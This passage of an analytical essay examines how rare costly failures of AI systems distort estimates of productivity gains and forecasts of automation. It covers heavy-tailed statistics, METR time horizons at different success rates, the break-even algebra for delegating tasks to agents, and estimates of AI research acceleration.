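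In simulations, such intervals can contain the true value far less often than they should. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) tested intervals for a ratio of two means, the quantity that matters for total hours. When the variance was infinite, the "90%" intervals from a standard method and one bootstrap method contained the true ratio less than 20% of the time. *Nonparametric methods for comparing distribution functionals for dependent samples* (2025) found that coverage also fell below the stated 95% when the data had a very heavy tail but finite variance. The bootstrap fell less far short there than the usual large-sample formula.

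Individual tasks are probably not that extreme, because a developer eventually gives up or asks for help. Thompson and Barber found that t tests and the bootstrap gave similar answers in most realistic cost comparisons, sometimes with only 15 to 20 patients per group. They therefore suggest using the bootstrap to check the t test. But agreement between the two methods gives only limited reassurance about rare failures, because both use the same recorded data. For example, if all 50 recorded times are identical, both methods give an interval of zero width.

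Modelling the tail separately can help. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) found that fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a flexible model for extreme values, improved the bootstrap's coverage in most scenarios. With more data, the intervals narrowed and errors in the model became noticeable. A few failures are also too little data to fit any tail model well.

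Small studies can use a cruder check by adding one plausible failure and recalculating. Adding a single 440-minute task to the 50 identical ones raises the mean from 40 minutes to about 48. Readers should know if one more bad task would reverse the conclusion about total hours. Researchers can check savings the same way by adding one very long task to the group without AI.

### Are tail estimates too noisy to publish?

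Some researchers may prefer to leave out tail estimates because a handful of cases determines them, and these estimates can indeed look more precise than they are. With 50 tasks, the 0.99 quantile is the longest time. One failure in 50 is consistent with any true rate from about 0.05% to 10.6%, so a headline saying that AI fails on 2% of tasks would be far too precise.

Leaving out the tail doesn't remove the noise, though, because any estimate of total hours already contains that noise. Readers who see only a median tend to assume that the tail did not change. Reporting a count, such as one failure in 50 tasks, with its interval shows readers how little they can learn about the tail from the study.

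Noisy counts also become useful when researchers combine them. If the true failure rate were 2%, twenty studies of 50 tasks each would contain 20 failures on average. If the tasks were independent, 20 failures would give an interval for the rate of about 1.2% to 3.1%. Pooling works only if the studies define failure the same way and report counts of zero. If every study without a failure left out its count, the pooled estimate would rise from about 2% to about 3.1%.

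### What a study should publish

METR's early-2025 trial is a useful model for future studies because its public data allowed Lijo to recalculate the result with a different average. The data set lists each task with the developer's forecasts and separates the time before code review from the time after it. However, Reinhart notes that METR started collecting the time after review only halfway through the trial.

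- A definition of failure, fixed before the trial starts and applied to tasks with and without AI.
- Data on every task, including an anonymous developer code, whether AI was allowed, the forecast, the working time and the elapsed time.
- The ratio of means with an interval, the median, an upper quantile and the mean of the slowest 5%, with the number of tasks behind each figure.
- Survival curves for both groups, and restricted means with their limits.
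- The number of unfinished tasks in each group, the time people spent on them and their reasons for stopping.
- The time that reviewers, maintainers and other colleagues spent on repairs, with the length of the follow-up period.
- Every rule for removing or capping times, with the results before and after applying it.

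## What costly failures mean for forecasts of automation

Forecasters mostly use measurements of AI to predict automation in one of two ways. They multiply the time AI saves on each kind of task by how much of that work people do, or they extrapolate the length of task that an agent can complete alone. Costly failures can distort both, because the first method requires a mean saving that includes the failures, and the second usually starts from tasks on which agents fail half the time.

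### Multiplying savings across tasks

If people spend a share w of their working time on one kind of task, and AI cuts the mean time for that task by a fraction m, AI frees a share w × m of their working time. Adding up w × m over every kind of task gives the total share freed. Economists usually weight tasks by cost instead of hours, but the calculation has the same form.

The economist Daron Acemoglu made a calculation of this kind in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He averaged early experiments to get a labour saving of about 27%, or about 14% of a task's full cost. He expected firms to find AI profitable within ten years for about 4.6% of tasks, weighted by economic importance. Multiplying the cost saving by this share gives a productivity gain of about 0.66% over the whole decade. He lowered this to 0.53% because some tasks depend heavily on context and have no clear measure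 of success. Agents can now do far more than the tools in those experiments, so the estimate is mainly of historical interest.

Anthropic reached a much larger figure in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). It used its model Claude to estimate, from 100,000 conversations, how long each task would have taken with and without AI. The typical estimated time saving was about 80%. Anthropic calculated that if such tools spread across the economy over ten years, they would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth. It acknowledged that the conversations do not show how long people spend checking the output.

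The estimate of m should include that missing time. Suppose a task takes 90 minutes by hand and 18 with Claude, a saving of 80%. If one conversation in ten leaves an error that takes five hours to fix later, the average saving falls from 72 minutes to 42, and m falls from 0.80 to 0.47. The task's contribution to the total falls by the same proportion, however common the task is.

In January 2026 Anthropic lowered its estimate of the gain from 1.8 points a year to between 1.0 and 1.2 by weighting each task's saving by how often Claude appeared to complete it. This is a clear improvement, but it treats a failed task as saving no time, when a failure can also waste time. The fall from 1.8 to 1.2 implies an average weight of about two thirds. At that weight, the gain would be about 0.9 points if each failure wasted half as much time as a success saves, and zero if each failure wasted twice as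 much time as a success saves.

A gain of zero is unlikely to persist, because people stop using AI for work when they can see that it loses them time. They can't do that if the losses appear months later or fall on a colleague. The method may also miss large savings. It compares AI with the time a competent professional would need, so it leaves out the extra time saved when an assistant helps somebody who would have been stuck for two days. Time saved on one stage of work may not raise final output by as much, as with the coding gains that shrank before release.

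### Extrapolating time horizons

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR gives people and agents the same tasks, fits a curve to each agent's success rate at different task lengths, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A 27-hour horizon does not mean the agent can work unattended for 27 hours. METR pointed out in January 2026 that agents are usually much faster than people on the tasks they complete.

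In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have 50%-success horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. At that pace, the horizon would pass a working month of 167 hours in about nine and a half months and a working year of 2,000 hours in a little under two years. METR had originally assumed a doubling time of six to seven months and projected a one-month horizon in 2030.

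In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By March she considered this much too conservative, writing in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval for that estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure is close to her original forecast, though METR used a different set of tasks.

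METR's treatment of slow and failed human attempts also affects the horizons. METR leaves out failed attempts and combines the successful ones with a geometric mean, and it estimates that ordinary means would be about 25% longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous forum author, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. An error in the other direction may be about as large. METR's March 2026 analysis concluded that the longest tasks are probably shorter than their recorded lengths. Correcting for this might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though the analysis could not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

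These errors have little effect on a forecast's date if they stay about the same size over time. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon that is 50% too long makes the forecast about two months too early. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The required success rate affects the date much more than these errors do.

### From 50% success to 99%

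The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert between success rates in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would take. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two. The horizon at success rate p is

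h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For h = 27 hours, this gives about 8.7 hours at 80% and about 23 minutes at 99%.

A constant failure rate would arise if a task were a chain of steps that all had to succeed, and if agents rarely recovered from their mistakes. Ord found that the resulting curve fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two, but called the evidence only suggestive. People's success rates fell more slowly than the model predicts. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20% at that length. They may have been better at correcting earlier mistakes, or the average may have combined people of different ability.

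METR uses a logistic curve on the logarithm of task length. With a slope β for each model, its formula for the horizon at success rate p is

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The forecast depends heavily on the slope, β. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, the 80% horizon was about a quarter of the 50% horizon, which implies a β of about 1. For Opus 4.6 it was about a tenth, which implies a β of about 0.6. The table applies both slopes to a 27-hour horizon, along with Ord's model and a Weibull curve. The Weibull curve allows the failure rate to fall as the task goes on, and its shape parameter here, 0.7, is illustrative. The last column assumes that every horizon keeps doubling in 3.6 months.

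| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Months until the 99% horizon reaches 27 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 23 minutes | 22 |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 6.8 hours | 3.0 hours | 16 minutes | 24 |
| Falling failure rate | 5.3 hours | 1.8 hours | 4 minutes | 31 |
| METR's curve, β = 0.6 | 2.7 hours | 42 minutes | 47 seconds | 40 |

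All four curves have the same 50% horizon, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 30. As a result, their forecasts of when agents could complete 27-hour tasks with 99% reliability differ by a year and a half.

It is unclear which curve is right, because METR tried about a dozen alternatives and several, including the Weibull, predicted held-out results about equally well. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model performed best. METR's usual method is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks. Replacing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes almost doubled its 80% horizon but cut its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. A few odd failures on short tasks can therefore lower a model's 80% horizon and raise its 50% horizon.

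In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. If the failure rate per minute of human time were constant, an AI would fail a 30-minute task almost 15 times as often as a 2-minute one when failures are rare. A 99% horizon of 23 minutes falls within this 2-to-30-minute range, where task length is a poor predictor of whether an agent will succeed.

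METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each range of lengths, while its suite had about 230 in total. If a model completed all 300 without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 1%. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of errors. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

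### When delegating a task saves time

A 50% or 99% horizon does not by itself determine which tasks are worth giving to an agent. That depends on how much human time a failure takes up and on whether anyone notices it. Let H be the time the task takes by hand, c the time for instructions and checking, q the chance of a failure that the check catches, and r the time needed to clean up before redoing the task by hand. Let x be the chance of a hidden failure and D the time it eventually costs. The expected human time is

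c + q × (r + H) + x × D

Delegating saves time if this is less than H. It extends the break-even rule to work that a person hands over completely.

Suppose a task takes a person 8 hours by hand. With an AI agent, giving instructions and checking the result take 1 hour, and each failure the check catches adds 2 hours of repair and 8 hours to redo the task. If the agent fails 20% of the time and the check catches every failure, the expected human time is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 hours, a saving of 5. But if the check misses some failures and each of those adds 100 hours, they cancel the whole saving once they occur in 5% of tasks.

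With a 27-hour horizon, Ord's model gives a failure rate of 19% on an 8-hour task, close to the 20% assumed here. METR's shallower curve gives 32%, which raises the expected time to 4.2 hours. The difference between the curves matters much less here than at a 99% success rate. If the check catches every failure, delegating saves time as long as the agent fails on fewer than 70% of such tasks. With caught failures at 20%, however, a rise in hidden failures from 1% to 4% cuts the saving from 4 hours to 1.

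METR warned in a January note that a 50% horizon of X hours does not mean people can delegate tasks shorter than X, because some critical, hard-to-check work needs success rates of 98% or more. The delegation rule supports this warning when failures are hidden, but it favors delegating work that is easy to check. Delegating such work saves an average of 2 hours on the 8-hour task, even at 50% success.

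### Review and redoing in GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval paper used a simpler version of this rule for professional tasks. An expert reviews the model's output and does the whole task by hand if the output isn't good enough. The expected time is therefore M + R + (1 − w) × H, where M is the model's running time, R is the review time, w is the share of outputs that are good enough, and H is the time the expert takes to do the task by hand.

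On average, the tasks took experts about 404 minutes by hand, and reviewing an output took about 109. GPT-5 needed a few minutes, and experts rated about 39% of its outputs at least as good as a professional's. The expected time is about 360 minutes, which gives the speedup of 1.12 times that Lijo quotes. The higher figure of 1.39 applies if the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, which takes (M + R)/w, or about 291 minutes. This formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If some tasks are beyond the model, the expert would go on reviewing bad attempts indefinitely.

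Review accounts for much of the remaining time. If review took as long as before, a newer model that produced acceptable work 80% of the time would give a speedup of about 2.1, and a model that never failed would give at most about 3.6.

The GDPval paper also notes that its calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. In the version with one attempt, the saving is about 44 minutes per task, so undetected errors that each waste 40 hours would cancel it if they occurred in about 1.8% of tasks. But the calculation may understate the saving, because an expert who rejects an output can often reuse parts of it instead of starting over.

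### Failures that take up little human time

If an agent spends ten hours on a wrong path overnight, its user may lose only the few minutes it takes to see that the result is useless. This makes it worth delegating even tasks on which the agent usually fails. Suppose a task takes 40 hours by hand, instructions and checking take 1 hour, and the user can discard a bad result. With a 20% chance of success, the expected human time is 1 + 0.8 × 40 = 33 hours. Delegating saves time on average whenever the chance of success exceeds 1 in 40.

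Running several attempts can improve the odds much further. If an automatic test can identify a correct solution, the user can run ten attempts at once for little extra human time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%, and the expected time falls to about 5.3 hours. A forecast that counts only typical tasks would leave out these savings, which amount to days.

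Repeated attempts make the quality of the test more important, though. Suppose the test also accepts 5% of wrong solutions. Each attempt then has a 20% chance of producing a correct solution and a 4% chance of producing a wrong one that passes, so one in six accepted solutions is wrong. If each of these adds 100 hours of work later, the expected time is about 19 hours. That is still less than half of the 40 hours, but more than three times the expected time with a perfect test.

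The benefit of retrying depends on the attempts being independent, as it does for restarts in search programs. In the 8-hour example with a 20% failure rate, one retry before switching to manual work lowers the expected time from 3 hours to 2 if the attempts are independent, but raises it to 3.6 hours if the same tasks fail every time.

METR argues that doubling an agent's time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways. This is a prediction, and METR's note gives no measurements of how repair time changes with the horizon. Suppose a developer now steps in eight times a week for 30 minutes each time. If a better agent needs help only four times a week, but each intervention takes an hour because the problem is harder to understand, she still spends four hours a week on it. Better checking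 tools could shorten those interventions.

METR says that to turn a horizon into a speedup, researchers would have to measure how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand at different combinations of task length and horizon. Cursor logs or screen recordings could provide this data. The data would give c and r in the delegation rule, but would give x and D only if the researchers followed the finished work for long enough.

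### Results on real work

Agents do worse on companies' internal tasks than on METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents speed up the company's research and where their performance is still uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running trained models).

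If a typical task in that range takes three hours, 46% success implies a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes under Ord's model, a tenth of METR's 27 hours. An agent with that horizon would fail about 87% of 8-hour tasks. Under the delegation rule, each task would take an average of 9.7 hours of human time, compared with 8 hours by hand. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, and research tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty.

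*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the time horizons extrapolated from METR's results for comparable models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. On this evidence, agents are still far from reliable on everyday research work, and forecasts that use test results as a guide to such work predict automation much too early.

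Naam addresses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. With 46% success at three hours, Ord's model gives an 80% horizon of about 52 minutes. If 15% of the tasks were impossible whatever their length, the same success rate would give about 18 minutes. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the shortfall at 80%, but not why the agents failed more than half of the longer tasks. They also still take human time, since somebody has to discover that the agent was not at fault.

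Epoch AI tested models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the grading criteria on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models covered met the employee standard on any task.

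The time a model saves depends on what it gets wrong, so a score of 82% does not mean that it saves 82% of the time. An employee can fix a badly chosen colour in a chart in a minute, but she may have to redo the analysis if the main conclusion of a report is wrong. Hong found that models relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings, which suggests that some of their faults were in the main conclusions. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This weakens the case for letting a model check its own results, at least on work without an objective test.

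METR's November results include a similar contrast. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the evaluations designed by AI useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Success is hardest to check on this kind of work, so hidden failures are probably more common there. But Epoch AI's tests measure whether a model can replace an employee's finished work. A model can fail every one and still give the employee a draft that saves hours.

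### Forecasts of AI research

The same questions affect estimates of how much AI speeds up its own development. Thomas Kwa of METR started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a July 2026 note, Kwa estimated what this implies for a researcher's total output. If researchers spent a share β of their time on coding before AI (a different quantity from the slope above), and code output rises by a factor M while everything else stays the same, a standard economic model gives

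M^β

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, output rises by a factor of 2.83. The result barely changes if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the estimate falls to a factor of between 2.33 and 2.66. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

The amount of merged code, like other counts of finished work, already reflects the time lost on abandoned attempts. It doesn't reflect hidden faults, and repairing them adds more code to the count. In Kwa's simplest model, the gain falls from 2.83 times to about 2.5 if such repairs take up 20% of researchers' non-coding time, and to 2 if they take up half of it. On these assumptions, costly failures alone are unlikely to cancel the gain, but they could do so together with other problems.

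Kwa thinks longer code is one of the most plausible of those problems. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. Applying the 1.83 estimate to Anthropic lowers the gain to about 2 times. Researchers may also write code of little value, such as a viewer for a project's task list, because it has become so easy.

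Nate Rush, who worked on that trial, gives these problems more weight. Rush agrees that a doubling of researcher output is plausible but objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from one metric. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code may be closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's formula then gives a gain of about 1.6 times. Neither estimate is based on a direct measurement of how useful Anthropic's code is.

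Researcher output is also only one input to progress. Kwa cites a formula by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress depends on labour with an exponent of 0.55 and computing power with an exponent of 0.45. Researchers who produce 2.83 times as much would then speed up progress by a factor of only 1.77, and doubling the speed of progress would require about 3.5 times the output.

A newer study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), used Anthropic's internal information to estimate how fast AI capabilities were advancing. As summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found that they were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. This result already reflects any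 time that Anthropic's researchers had lost to failed attempts and repairs, so it is better evidence about the net effect than a sum of task savings. It can't include losses from faults that nobody has found yet. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check how much of the acceleration came from AI.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra did not see the unredacted version. A naive extrapolation with compounding acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year. That would require the human time spent directing, checking and repairing AI work to keep falling relative to output. If each remaining failure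 takes longer to find and fix, as METR expects in its January note, the acceleration could slow even while time horizons keep doubling.
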